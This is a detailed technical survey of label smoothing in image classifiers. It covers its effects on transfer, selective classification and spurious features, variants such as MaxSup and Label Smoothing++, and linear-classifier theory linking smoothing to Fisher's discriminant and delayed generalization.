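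Simon Kornblith and two colleagues reported in 2018 that smoothing hurts transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses and fitted probes for eight other image datasets. Smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6% but lowered probe accuracy on seven of the eight datasets. The largest drop was on Stanford Cars, from 60.3% to 54.8%. The exception was a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.9%. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, so the two tasks depend on much the same distinctions.

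Label smoothing was among the milder losses Kornblith and colleagues tested. Cosine softmax, which compares features and templates by angle alone, tied with one other loss for the best ImageNet accuracy, 77.9%, but reached only 36.7% on Cars. They found that the losses with better ImageNet accuracy also separated the ImageNet classes more strongly relative to the variation within each class.

The damage is mostly confined to the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues found consistent differences between networks trained with different losses only in the last third of the layers. When they fine-tuned the whole network on each new task, average accuracy was 86.2% after training with hard labels and 86.3% after label smoothing. The problem therefore matters little with full fine-tuning.

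Zhou and colleagues repeated the probe test with their own ResNet-50 networks, in which smoothing had reduced within-class variation on validation images from 0.331 to 0.254. Their headline result is that smoothing lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 74.6%, but most of that gap comes from how they fitted the probe. With a wider search over the strength of the probe's weight penalty, accuracy was 91.74% with hard labels and 90.14% with smoothing, which reduces the loss from 6.8 points to 1.6. These better-tuned results are the ones to compare with those of Kornblith and colleagues.

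| New task | Kornblith and colleagues, hard labels | Kornblith and colleagues, smoothed | Zhou and colleagues, hard labels | Zhou and colleagues, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 91.74% | 90.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 75.2% | 75.35% | 71.28% |
| Food-101 | 74.6% | 72.7% | 72.44% | 67.76% |
| Pets | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.30% | 91.96% |

Smoothing lowered probe accuracy in every comparison except Kornblith and colleagues' result on pets, and the losses were larger in the newer experiments. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues raised the smoothing rate during training. Their probe's accuracy fell even more on CUB, from 70.21% to 64.50%, as one would expect if smoothing removes the fine detail that distinguishes bird species.

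The fall in within-class variation does not fully explain these losses, because neither the raw variation nor its share of the features' total spread puts the methods in order of transfer accuracy. Smoothing also shrank the total spread, from 0.595 to 0.472 on validation images, so within-class variation fell only from 56% to 54% of it. A penalty on the size of all the logits left more within-class variation than smoothing did, 0.314, but still gave a less accurate probe on CIFAR-10, at 72.4% under the narrower search.

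### Splitting the smoothing term

Zhou and colleagues blame part of the damage on examples that the network currently gets wrong. Their argument starts from the logit form of the loss, in which smoothing adds α × (labelled logit − average logit) to the hard-label loss. Since the average is a sum over all K classes divided by K, the added term equals

(α/K) × Σ_k (z_y − z_k).

The sum splits into classes whose logits lie below the labelled one and classes whose logits lie above it:

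(α/K) × Σ_{z_k < z_y} (z_y − z_k) + (α/K) × Σ_{z_k > z_y} (z_y − z_k).

Minimizing the first sum pulls the labelled logit down towards the lower ones, which limits overconfidence. The second sum is zero if the network classifies the example correctly. If the network misclassifies the example, the sum is negative, and training can lower it further by pushing the labelled logit further below the logits that wrongly exceed it. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification.

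The name overstates the effect, because the smoothed loss still includes the hard-label loss. Suppose a ten-class network gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". Hard labels push the "dog" logit up with a force of 0.8 and the "cat" logit down with a force of 0.6, for a combined force of 1.4. With α = 0.1, the forces are 0.71 and 0.59, or 1.3 combined. Smoothing always reduces the combined force by α. On a misclassified example, the combined hard-label force is at least 1, so the network still corrects its mistake, but more slowly.

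The split also attributes most of the slowdown to the wrong sum. On ImageNet, if one wrong class outranks the labelled one, the second sum accounts for only 0.2% of the slowdown. The rest comes from the supposedly useful first sum, which lowers the labelled logit whether or not it is the largest.

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately on DeiT-Small, without the augmentations that mix images and labels.

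| Added to the hard-label loss | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.21% |
| Full smoothing term | 75.91% |
| First sum only | 75.98% |
| Second sum only | 73.63% |
| MaxSup | 76.12% |

The drop to 73.63% is weaker evidence against the second sum than it looks, because the test divided each sum by the number of classes in it instead of by K. With 1,000 classes and one wrong class scoring above the correct one, this makes the second sum 1,000 times as strong as in ordinary smoothing. Removing the second sum from the full term improved accuracy by only 0.07 points, less than the usual variation between runs.

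MaxSup, short for Max Suppression, changes the more important part. It replaces the labelled logit in the smoothing term with the largest one:

α × (largest logit − average logit).

For a correctly classified example, this is the same as label smoothing. For the misclassified dog, it pushes the "cat" logit down with an extra force of 0.09 and the "dog" logit up with an extra 0.01, so the total force closing the gap between them is 1.5 instead of 1.3. The only extra computation is one maximum over the logits.

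MaxSup beat ordinary smoothing on every network Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet, with 77.69% against 76.91% for ResNet-50 and 76.49% against 76.08% for DeiT-Small in the main comparison. These gains are as large as the gain from smoothing itself on ResNet-50. MaxSup also recovered between half and two-thirds of the probe accuracy lost to smoothing on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101, CUB and a flower dataset. On CUB, the probe reached 67.29% with MaxSup, 64.50% with smoothing and 70.21% with hard labels. MaxSup therefore reduces the loss but does not remove it, which makes sense because it treats correctly classified examples, the large majority late in training, exactly as smoothing does.

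### Knowing when to abstain

A selective classifier answers only when it is confident enough and passes the remaining cases to a person or another system. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those answers. The usual measure of confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Because the user chooses the threshold, only the order of inputs by confidence matters, and the classifier works well if its mistakes have lower confidence than its correct answers.

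Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in α. They used a ResNet-50 and a Transformer on ImageNet, and a network that classifies every pixel on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Smoothing slightly lowered the error when the networks answered everything, but it raised the risk at lower coverage, and the increase grew with α. With risk limited to 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, both the hard-label and the smoothed network mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed one did so with high confidence.

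This seems odd, because smoothing keeps the targets in the same order. Suppose the network predicts class m for an input, and m is correct with probability c. The expected target for m is c with hard labels and (1 − α)c + α/K with smoothing. The smoothed target still rises with c, so a network that fitted it perfectly would rank its predictions the same way.

Real networks do not fit every input equally well, and the training forces then matter. Subtracting one target from the other shows that smoothing adds a downward force of

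α × (c − 1/K)

on the top logit. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the force is 0.09 if the prediction is certainly correct, 0.04 if it is correct half the time and 0.01 if it is correct one time in five. Smoothing therefore holds down the confidence of good predictions more than that of bad ones, which brings the two groups closer together and lets some mistakes overtake correct answers.

Xia and colleagues undid most of the damage after training with logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed. This method divides each example's logits by a measure of their overall size before computing the confidence. This lowers the confidence of examples with a large top logit, which compensates for the uneven suppression during training. The method needs no retraining, which is useful because many published ImageNet networks were trained with smoothing, though their descriptions don't always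 mention it.

This is consistent with the common finding that smoothing improves calibration, the agreement between average confidence and average accuracy. A network can have the right average confidence and still be more confident in mistakes than in correct answers. Müller and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.150 with hard labels to 0.024 with α = 0.05. They also reduced the gap to 0.021 by choosing a temperature for the hard-label network after training, so someone who needs both calibration and reliable abstention has little reason to accept the drawbacks of smoothing.

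### Keeping the similarities between classes

MaxSup leaves the even spread of α over the classes alone. *Label Smoothing++* changes it. For each class y it learns a list C_y of probabilities for the other K − 1 classes and trains on

(1 − α) × one-hot label + α × C_y,

with α = 0.1. The labelled class always gets 0.9, and the network learns how to divide the remaining 0.1. On CIFAR-10, dogs came to have more of it on "cat" than on unrelated classes.

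If the targets were learned with the ordinary cross-entropy, the network could reduce the loss by making its targets easier, which would push all of α onto a single class. To avoid this, Sachin Chhabra, Hemanth Venkateswara and Baoxin Li, who designed the method, use two losses. They update the network on the cross-entropy between targets and predictions with C held fixed, and they update C on the cross-entropy with the two distributions swapped and the network held fixed. C starts out uniform, so training begins with nearly ordinary smoothing.

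The resulting clusters on FashionMNIST were about as compact as with smoothing, but the distances between their centres again reflected which kinds of clothing look alike. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 reached 85.06%, against 84.58% with smoothing and 83.96% with hard labels. The gains over smoothing were larger on CIFAR-100, at more than two points for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but the comparison figures there came from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

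The method also produced the best teachers in all seven distillation tests, though often by a small margin. When a ResNet-34 taught a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the student reached 79.90% accuracy, compared with 79.40% from a teacher trained with ordinary label smoothing and 78.67% from one trained on hard labels. Teachers trained with ordinary smoothing beat hard-label teachers in six of the seven tests, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' findings.

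Chhabra and colleagues then discarded the teacher and trained students directly on the learned table C. On CIFAR-100 this worked almost as well as a real teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a ShuffleNet student reached 64.10% this way, against 66.89% from the teacher that had produced the table. The gap shows the limit of storing similarities by class. Every dog gets the same target, so the table can record that dogs resemble cats but not which dogs resemble cats most.

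Compact clusters are an advantage in open-set recognition, where a classifier has to recognize the classes it knows and reject images of classes it has never seen. If the known classes take up little of the feature space, an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside them. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, therefore vary the strength of smoothing from one example to the next. They work with losses that pull each example's features towards its own class and push features apart in general, and they prove that smoothing weakens only the pull. Their rate for example i is

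α_i = 2α / (1 + exp(a × u_i)),

where u_i is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class, and a is a positive constant chosen for each dataset and loss. With α = 0.2 and a = 3, an example that the network classifies with full confidence gets a rate of 0.38, one on the boundary gets 0.2, and a confidently misclassified one gets only 0.02. The hard examples feel a stronger pull towards their class.

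Bahavan and colleagues added this to four existing losses and tested them on birds, aircraft and cars, with three runs each. Most results improved, by up to 4.7% relative, but many changes were below 1% and some were negative. Adding it to one loss, ConOSR, lowered closed-set accuracy on birds from 75.89% to 75.42%. The method still divides each α_i evenly over the classes, so it does not restore similarities the way Label Smoothing++ does. It is designed to produce tighter clusters, which is the opposite of what a linear probe needs.

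The evidence on whether smoothing harms the detection of unknown inputs is mixed. Several earlier studies attributed worse detection of unfamiliar images to smoothing. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested networks that identify 102 online services from their encrypted traffic. With two scores based on the logits, a small network trained with α = 0.05 detected unknown services better than every small network distilled at T = 4, but worse than the same network trained without smoothing or distillation. The suggested explanation is that smoothing may harm detection mainly when the unknown inputs are very different from the training data. The unknown inputs in this test were other services of the same kind.

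## How label smoothing moves the decision boundary

The clusters described so far form while a network is learning its features. Label smoothing also changes the decision boundary when the features are fixed and only a linear classifier on top of them is trained, as in a linear probe. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi solved much of this case in their 2026 paper on logit penalties.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and one weight vector w. The quantity z = y(w · x) is the amount by which the labelled class's logit exceeds the other's, so z is positive when the classifier is right. The boundary is the set of points where w · x = 0. It depends only on the direction of w, since doubling w doubles every logit and changes no decision. We can simplify the picture by replacing each example x with yx, which flips the examples of the second class through the origin. The classifier must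 then give every example a positive logit.

### Hard labels and the widest margin

A training set is linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. On such data, minimizing the hard-label loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)) per example, makes w grow without limit, so only its direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent it converges to the direction with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example.

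At large logits the loss is almost exactly e^(−z), so gradient descent moves w towards each example with a weight of about e^(−z). If one example has a logit of 10 and another, twice as far from the boundary, has a logit of 20, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. This ratio keeps growing as w gets longer, so w eventually becomes a weighted sum of only the examples closest to the boundary, which is the condition that defines the widest-margin direction.

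The direction of the weights converges slowly. For almost all datasets, its error shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. The loss falls like 1/t, and the weights grow in proportion to ln t. The starting point doesn't affect the final direction, but the optimizer can. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, leads to a different direction.

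### Why a finite target changes the aim

With smoothing, the finite gap that minimizes an example's loss is, for two classes,

z* = ln(2/α − 1),

or 2.9 at α = 0.1. An example whose logit is above z* pulls w back, so distant examples no longer drop out, and training gathers all the logits as closely as it can around z*.

A dataset of three examples that lie at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) after flipping shows the difference. Both features favour the right class in every example, but the first always has the same value, while the second varies.

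| | Direction (1, 1) | Direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from boundary to closest example | 1.41 | 1 |
| Hard-label loss when w has length 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0067 |
| Logits at the best length for α = 0.1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2.9, 2.9, 2.9 |
| Smoothed loss at that length | 0.215 | 0.199 |

Hard labels lead to the direction (1, 1), which uses both features equally because using the second one moves the closest example further from the boundary. Smoothing leads to (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. This turns the boundary by 45 degrees, although both boundaries classify all three examples correctly.

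### The least relative spread

Real data rarely allow identical logits, so the classifier has to balance a small spread of the logits against a large mean. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi showed that for Gaussian data the best direction minimizes the ratio σ/μ, where μ is the mean of the logits and σ is their standard deviation. Let the flipped examples have mean m and covariance matrix C, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The proof has four steps.

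1. Whatever w is, the logits follow a Gaussian distribution with μ = w · m and σ² = wᵀCw.
2. Making w longer multiplies μ and σ by the same factor, so the ratio σ/μ depends only on the direction of w.
3. The loss on each example is a convex function of its logit. If the mean stays fixed and the spread grows, the average of a convex function cannot fall, because the logits that move the wrong way cost at least as much as the others save.
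4. Take two directions and give the one with the larger ratio its best possible length. Now scale the other until its mean logit is the same. Its spread is smaller, so its loss is lower. The best direction must therefore have the smallest ratio.

The remaining problem is to minimize wᵀCw/(w · m)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the solution is w ∝ C⁻¹m, which is the linear discriminant Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. If the features vary independently, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so if two features have the same mean, the one with lower variance gets more weight.

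The Gaussian assumption is unnecessary if the loss is quadratic, (z − a)² for some target a. For a given direction, the best length leaves a loss of a²r²/(1 + r²), where r = σ/μ. This loss rises with r, so the best direction is again the one with the smallest ratio, whatever the distribution. On a finite training set, m and C become the sample mean and covariance, and there must be fewer features than examples so that C has an inverse. The smoothed loss is nearly quadratic close to its minimum, so the result should also hold approximately for any data whose logits lie close together.

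The hard-label loss is also convex, and steps 1 to 4 apply to it when the data are a complete Gaussian distribution. The tails of a Gaussian extend to both sides of every boundary, so no w separates the data and the best w is finite. Hard and smoothed labels therefore give the same boundary with unlimited Gaussian data. The boundaries differ when the training set is small enough to be separable, because the hard-label boundary then depends on the few examples that happen to lie closest to it. In *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) report a similar result without the Gaussian assumption. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both kinds of label lead to the lowest possible error rate.

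### What the smoothing rate still controls

The target a does not appear in Fisher's formula. In the two-class case the best logit is 5.3 at α = 0.01, 2.9 at α = 0.1 and 1.4 at α = 0.4, but under a quadratic loss the classifier reaches a different target by scaling all its weights by the same factor, which leaves the boundary where it is. For Gaussian data the direction does not depend on α at all, and for other data it should change little.

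Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi checked this on Gaussian data with 2,000 examples and 200, 1,400 or 1,800 features. The direction of w changed abruptly between no penalty and a small one, then stayed almost constant as the penalty grew, while the length of w kept changing. With very few examples, the direction settled only at a larger penalty, because a small sample approximates a Gaussian poorly.

They also tested 1,500 examples with 1,000 features, replacing the Gaussian noise with noise from Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. They used 2.1, 3 and 20 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean heavier tails. At 20 the distribution is close to Gaussian, and at 2.1 its variance is barely finite. The direction still stayed close to Fisher's. The theory does not guarantee this, and the direction can differ from Fisher's with only three examples. When they added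 a term to a quadratic loss to penalize only negative logits, w turned by a moderate angle.

Most of these simulations used the loss (1 − α) × (hard-label loss) + α × z², which penalizes the squared logit z instead of smoothing the labels. For the same α, the two methods have quite different best logits.

| Weight of squared-logit penalty | Best logit | Smoothing rate with the same best logit |
|---|---|---|
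| 0.001 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.84 |

A penalty weight of 0.4, which several of the simulations used, therefore corresponds to far more smoothing than people normally use, though the insensitivity to α makes this less of a problem. The two penalties also differ on examples that are already far on the correct side. Smoothing pulls the logit back with a force that never exceeds α/2, while the force of the squared penalty grows in proportion to the logit. Heavy-tailed data produce many such examples, so the Student's t result may not carry over exactly to smoothing.

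### A signal among noisy features

The change in direction has its largest effect when many of a classifier's features are useless. In Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi's main model, one direction in feature space carries the signal. Each example's value along that direction is yμ_f plus noise of standard deviation σ_f. Every other direction contains only noise, with standard deviation σ_n. The ideal classifier puts all its weight on the signal direction. When the number of features d and the number of training examples N are both large, the outcome depends on the ratio d/N.

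When the signal is perfectly clean (σ_f = 0), a boundary that uses only the signal makes no mistakes on training data or new data, but training with hard labels does not always find it. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) proved in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* that the outcome depends on whether the noise features contain a direction along which all the flipped training examples are positive by chance.

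If some direction in the noise features happens to separate the training examples with a margin of M, the widest-margin solution uses it along with the signal. The signal alone gives a margin of μ_f, and combining the two gives a wider margin of √(μ_f² + M²). But the noise direction doesn't help classify new examples, so test accuracy stays below 100% however long training continues. If no such direction exists, the weights on the noise features settle at finite values while the signal weight grows without limit. The noise then matters less and less, and test accuracy approaches 100%.

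Wendel's 1962 theorem implies that, for N random points and d noise features, the probability that a lucky direction exists equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 2,000 examples, this probability is close to zero at 900 features and close to one at 1,100. For large datasets, it rises abruptly from near zero to near one around d/N = 1/2.

Label smoothing moves the point where the model starts putting weight on noise features to d/N = 1. If w lies along the signal and has the right length, every training example has a logit of exactly z*, which minimizes its loss, so no other w can have a lower loss. Any w that matches this loss must satisfy N equations in d unknowns, w · (yx) = z* for each example. When d is smaller than N, random noise leaves only one solution, the one that ignores the noise. When d is larger than N, there are infinitely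 many solutions, and training ends at one that puts weight on the noise features.

The argument holds for any positive α and any convex penalty that gives each example a finite best logit. It does not hold for weight decay. In the simulations, a classifier with weight decay and no smoothing failed to reach 100% accuracy across the range between 1/2 and 1. Weight decay penalizes weights equally in every direction, while a squared-logit penalty penalizes them more along directions in which the examples vary more, so it discourages reliance on large noise in particular. This difference between smoothing and weight decay contrasts with the unconstrained features model, where the features could move to suit the classifier and smoothing had the same effect at the optimum as stronger penalties on the features and templates. Here the features are fixed.

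The clean signal is doing much of the work in this result. For a quadratic loss and Gaussian data, standard results on large random matrices give the test accuracy for any σ_f above zero as

Φ(Δ²√(1 − d/N) / √(Δ² + d/N)),

where Δ = μ_f/σ_f and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. The ideal classifier reaches Φ(Δ). If the signal is ten times its own noise, accuracy is still 99.9% at d/N = 0.9. If it is only twice its noise, the ideal is 97.7%, and the classifier gets 93% at d/N = 0.4, 84% at 0.7 and 72% at 0.9. At d = N it is guessing. So 1 is the threshold for perfect accuracy with a perfect signal, and a classifier on realistic features would start losing accuracy well before it.

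### Delayed generalization

When d/N is between 1/2 and 1, a lightly smoothed classifier first learns the wrong solution and later corrects it. This resembles grokking, in which training accuracy becomes perfect early and test accuracy rises only much later. Researchers first reported grokking in 2022, in a small Transformer learning modular arithmetic.

Hard labels already delay generalization when d/N is just below 1/2. The classifier eventually generalizes because no lucky direction exists, but some directions come close, and the noise weights grow large before they settle. The signal weight has to outgrow them, and it grows only with the logarithm of time. Beck and colleagues proved in 2024 that the delay can be made arbitrarily long by moving d/N closer to 1/2 and making the noise larger relative to the signal. Under plain gradient descent, both changes are needed.

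With smoothing, the delay comes from the size of α. Early in training, the logits are far below z* and the smoothed loss is almost the same as the hard-label loss, so the weights move toward the widest margin, including any that comes from chance noise. The two losses differ noticeably only when the logits get close to z*. Even then, the correction that evens out the logits is weak, and it gets weaker as α shrinks, because the curvature of the two-class loss at its minimum is (α/2)(1 − α/2), about 0.05 at α = 0.1 and 0.005 at α = 0.01.

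Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi simulated this for 200,000 training steps, using 2,000 examples with 1,400 features, a clean signal of size 0.1 and noise of size 1. Without a penalty, the classifier overfitted and stayed that way. With squared-logit penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it generalized after a delay, which was longer for smaller penalties, and the test loss rose before it fell. A ten-class version behaved the same way. When they plotted the logits for three of its classes on a plane, the points first spread out to separate the training examples and later collapsed onto the corners of a triangle.

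The claim that any positive α gives the same boundary applies only to the end of training. After a fixed number of steps, a classifier trained with a tiny α is still close to the hard-label one, so stopping there gives no benefit from smoothing.

### The size of the noise

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi also proved that when d/N is below 1, the accuracy of the smoothed classifier does not depend on σ_n, even with a noisy signal. If every noise feature becomes ten times as large, dividing the corresponding weights by ten restores all the training logits, and so the training loss. The new optimum is therefore the old one with those weights rescaled. This changes the direction of w, but the logits of new examples stay the same because their noise features are also ten times as large.

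The proof requires only that the loss depend on the weights through the logits and have a single finite minimum. Hard labels therefore give the same invariance whenever the training set is not separable. When it is separable, the minimum is at infinity, and the direction gradient descent takes depends on the length of the weights. Larger noise features then allow a wider margin and get more of the weight. As σ_n grew, hard-label accuracy fell towards 50% at d/N = 0.7 but levelled off above 50% at d/N = 0.4. Weight decay also breaks the invariance, since rescaling the weights changes the penalty.

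The invariance holds only if the noise has the same size in training and in use. It is not guaranteed for an input property that changes only after training, such as a spurious feature.

### Where smoothing gives no advantage

The invariance can also make the boundary worse. Small noise features can widen the margin only if the weights are long, so a classifier trained on hard labels uses them little. Smoothing does not penalize long weights, so a classifier trained with it uses a tiny noise feature as readily as a large one. When the signal is itself noisy, hard labels therefore give the better boundary at small σ_n, and smoothing gives the better one once σ_n passes a threshold that depends on σ_f and d/N. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi mapped this threshold at d/N = 0.7 and 0.4 and found that the region where smoothing helps differs in shape between the two.

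In very high dimensions, the smoothed loss and the widest margin give the same boundary. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, studied when every training example is equally close to the widest-margin boundary. When this happens, the widest-margin direction is also the shortest w that gives every example the same logit. Gradient descent on the smoothed loss converges to this w if it starts from zero. For independent Gaussian features and labels that do not depend on them, they proved that the examples become equally close abruptly at about d = 2N ln N, where d is the number of features and N the number of examples. With 2,000 examples, that is about 30,000 features, or 15 per example. Several other distributions had the same threshold in their experiments. Smoothing can therefore change the boundary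 of a separable problem up to a large but finite number of features.

Hard labels are also hard to beat when there are few features and plenty of data. If the true log-odds of the two classes are a linear function of the features, training a linear classifier on hard labels is maximum-likelihood estimation, and no other method is more efficient in large samples. In this setting, Yamasaki and Tanaka tested a related method that smooths the predicted probabilities as well as the targets, so the logits can still grow without limit. At α = 0.2 it was 76% to 98% as efficient as hard labels, depending on the true weights. At 76%, it needs about a third more data for the same precision. The ranking tended to reverse when they replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single point whose label was very unlikely under the model, since their loss limits the influence of any one example. Ordinary smoothing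 has no such limit, because its loss on badly misclassified examples still grows in proportion to how wrong the logit is.

### Checks on real features

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi tested two of their predictions on the penultimate features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They froze the network, extracted its 512 features for CIFAR-10 images, and used a squared-logit penalty to train a linear classifier on 1,000 of the images. They tested it on 9,000 others. The ratio of features to training images, d/N, was 0.51, close to the hard-label threshold.

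Test accuracy rose sharply when they added the penalty and then hardly changed as they strengthened it. Accuracy at very small penalties differed from this plateau, which they attributed to the features not being Gaussian. To test the second prediction, they split each feature vector into a part in the directions that separate the class means and a part orthogonal to them, then multiplied the orthogonal part by different factors. This reduced accuracy substantially without the penalty and less with it, though the penalized classifier was not perfectly invariant.

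This supports the theory for a linear classifier on frozen features, where hard labels were likely to do badly because there were so few images per feature. A network trained from scratch can change its features to suit the loss, so the finite target may matter less or even do harm. Yamasaki and Tanaka trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary smoothing and with their own version, which leaves the logits free to grow. At α = 0.2, the error rate was 7.8% with ordinary smoothing and 7.0% with their version, which also did better at every other smoothing rate up to 0.8. They conclude that limiting the logits is a drawback of smoothing. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the two methods also penalize mistakes differently, the networks were trained without weight decay, and the researchers chose the training epoch by its results on the test set. Still, it is a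 reason to be careful about attributing the accuracy gains of deep networks to the finite target alone.

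## Why label smoothing can favour a spurious feature

A linear classifier trained on smoothed labels gives the most weight to features that vary little within a class, however faint they are. This helps when the steady feature is the signal, but a spurious feature can be steady too. For example, every cow in a dataset may stand in the same green field, while the cows differ in colour, size and pose. In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) proved that under certain conditions smoothing makes a linear classifier learn a steady feature, such as the field, and ignore a varying one, such as the cow. Their ICLR 2025 version describes this preference as a strength as well as a weakness, because it goes along with good accuracy on ordinary image benchmarks.

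### A faint background and a variable object

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, a background y(0.1 ± 0.005) and an object y(1 ± 0.3), where y is the class (+1 or −1) and the two ± signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus. Either number alone identifies the class of every training image. On average, the background is a tenth as strong as the object, but it varies by only 5% of its average, while the object varies by 30%.

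With a quadratic loss, the best classifier follows Fisher's direction, which weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance. The relative weights are 0.1/0.005² = 4,000 for the background and 1/0.3² ≈ 11 for the object. At α = 0.1 the best logit is 2.94, and scaling the weights so that the average logit equals this gives 28.6 for the background and 0.08 for the object. The background then contributes 2.86 of the 2.94.

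Suppose the background changes sign at test time but the object stays the same, as in a photo of a cow in the other class's usual setting. The logits, which lay between 2.8 and 3.1 in training, now lie between −2.95 and −2.6, so the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of at least 93% on every example.

Hard labels instead lead to the widest-margin boundary. The flipped training example closest to the origin is (0.095, 0.7), and the widest-margin direction points at it, so the object gets about seven times the weight of the background. With those weights, the smallest training logit is 0.499. Flipping the background lowers it only to 0.480, so every prediction stays correct.

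Under smoothing, each feature's share of the average logit is proportional to the square of the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. This squared ratio is 400 for the background and 11 for the object. Brightness cancels out of the ratio, so a background ten times fainter with the same 5% variation would dominate just as much. The object would have the larger share only if the background varied by more than 30% of its mean.

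### The weight-decay theorem

Chidambaram and Ge's theorems cover linear classifiers with two classes and any number of inputs. The inputs fall into a low-variance group, which represents the background, and a high-variance group, which represents the object. They must be bounded and have mean zero, and both classes must occur. The weight vector has a part w_b that acts on the background and a part w_o that acts on the object.

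For training with hard labels and weight decay, they assume that the object separates the classes better than the background does. Precisely, for every unit vector u in the background inputs there is a unit vector v in the object inputs such that

y(v · x) > y(u · x)

for essentially every example. Under this assumption, the best classifier satisfies

‖w_o‖² ≥ ½‖w‖²,

so at least half of the squared weight is on the object, whatever the strength of the weight decay. Their proof starts from a classifier that breaks this rule and shows that moving weight from background to object lowers the loss.

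The condition for a minimum gives a shorter proof. If the penalty is (β/2)‖w‖², then at the minimum

βw = average of (1 − p) yx,

where p is the probability the classifier gives to an example's label. The weight vector is therefore a sum of flipped examples with positive coefficients. Let u be the unit vector along w_b. Then β‖w_b‖ is the average of (1 − p) y(u · x). By assumption some v in the object inputs makes every term larger, so β‖w_b‖ is less than β(v · w_o), which is at most β‖w_o‖. The object part must be the longer of the two.

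The same rule applies to the widest-margin direction, because it is also a positive sum of flipped examples. Chidambaram and Ge state this as a corollary, which covers training with hard labels and no weight decay if gradient descent runs long enough.

With smoothing, the coefficient 1 − p becomes 1 − α/2 − p, which is negative for any example whose logit exceeds the value that minimises the smoothed loss. These examples subtract from the weight vector, and the object tends to be most prominent in those with the largest logits.

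Chidambaram and Ge call this assumption strong, and it implies linear separability, although they write that it does not. Applying it to u and −u gives two object directions, v and v′. Adding the two inequalities gives y((v + v′) · x) > 0 for essentially every example, so the object inputs alone are enough to classify essentially every example correctly. The theorem therefore covers only problems where the object is a perfect cue and is also stronger than the background on every image.

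### The smoothing theorem

For smoothing, Chidambaram and Ge drop the separability assumption and need only two conditions. The average flipped background must not be zero, so that the background carries some information about the class. The object must vary in every direction by at least some fixed amount, r, after flipping. If C_b is the covariance matrix of the flipped background, every minimizer of the smoothed loss, for any α between 0 and 1, satisfies

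‖w_o‖ < constant × ‖C_b‖.

As the background's variation goes to zero, so does the weight on the object, even if the object is a perfect cue.

The proof compares two classifiers. For bounded weights and inputs, the curvature of the smoothed loss lies between two positive numbers, c₁ and c₂. If the logits average the best value, z*, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most c₂/2 times their variance. A classifier that uses only the background can put its average logit at z*, and its logits vary only as much as the background does. Its excess loss is therefore at most

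(c₂/2) × w_bᵀC_b w_b,

which vanishes as the background becomes constant. A classifier whose object weights have length ε has logits with a variance of about rε² or more, so its excess loss is at least about c₁rε²/2. When the background is steady enough, this classifier loses unless ε is tiny.

These two bounds make ε proportional to the square root of the background's variance, so it shrinks more slowly than the theorem states. In the worked example, the features vary independently and the object's weight shrinks in proportion to the variance. Halving the background's variation from 0.005 to 0.0025, which quarters its variance, cuts the object's weight from 0.08 to 0.02. If the two features vary together, Fisher's formula gives the square-root rate. In both cases, the object's weight approaches zero as the background's variance does.

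The constant also depends on α, because c₁ and the size of the weights do. For a very small α, the best logit is large, the loss is nearly flat around it, and a background that still varies somewhat may not be steady enough for the bound to be informative.

Chidambaram and Ge checked both theorems on artificial data that matches their assumptions. They drew 5,000 examples with ten inputs, five fixed at 0.1y and five drawn uniformly between y and 100y. The norm of the weights on the five variable inputs fell to effectively zero as soon as the label smoothing strength α rose above zero, but it stayed clearly above zero at every strength of weight decay tested.

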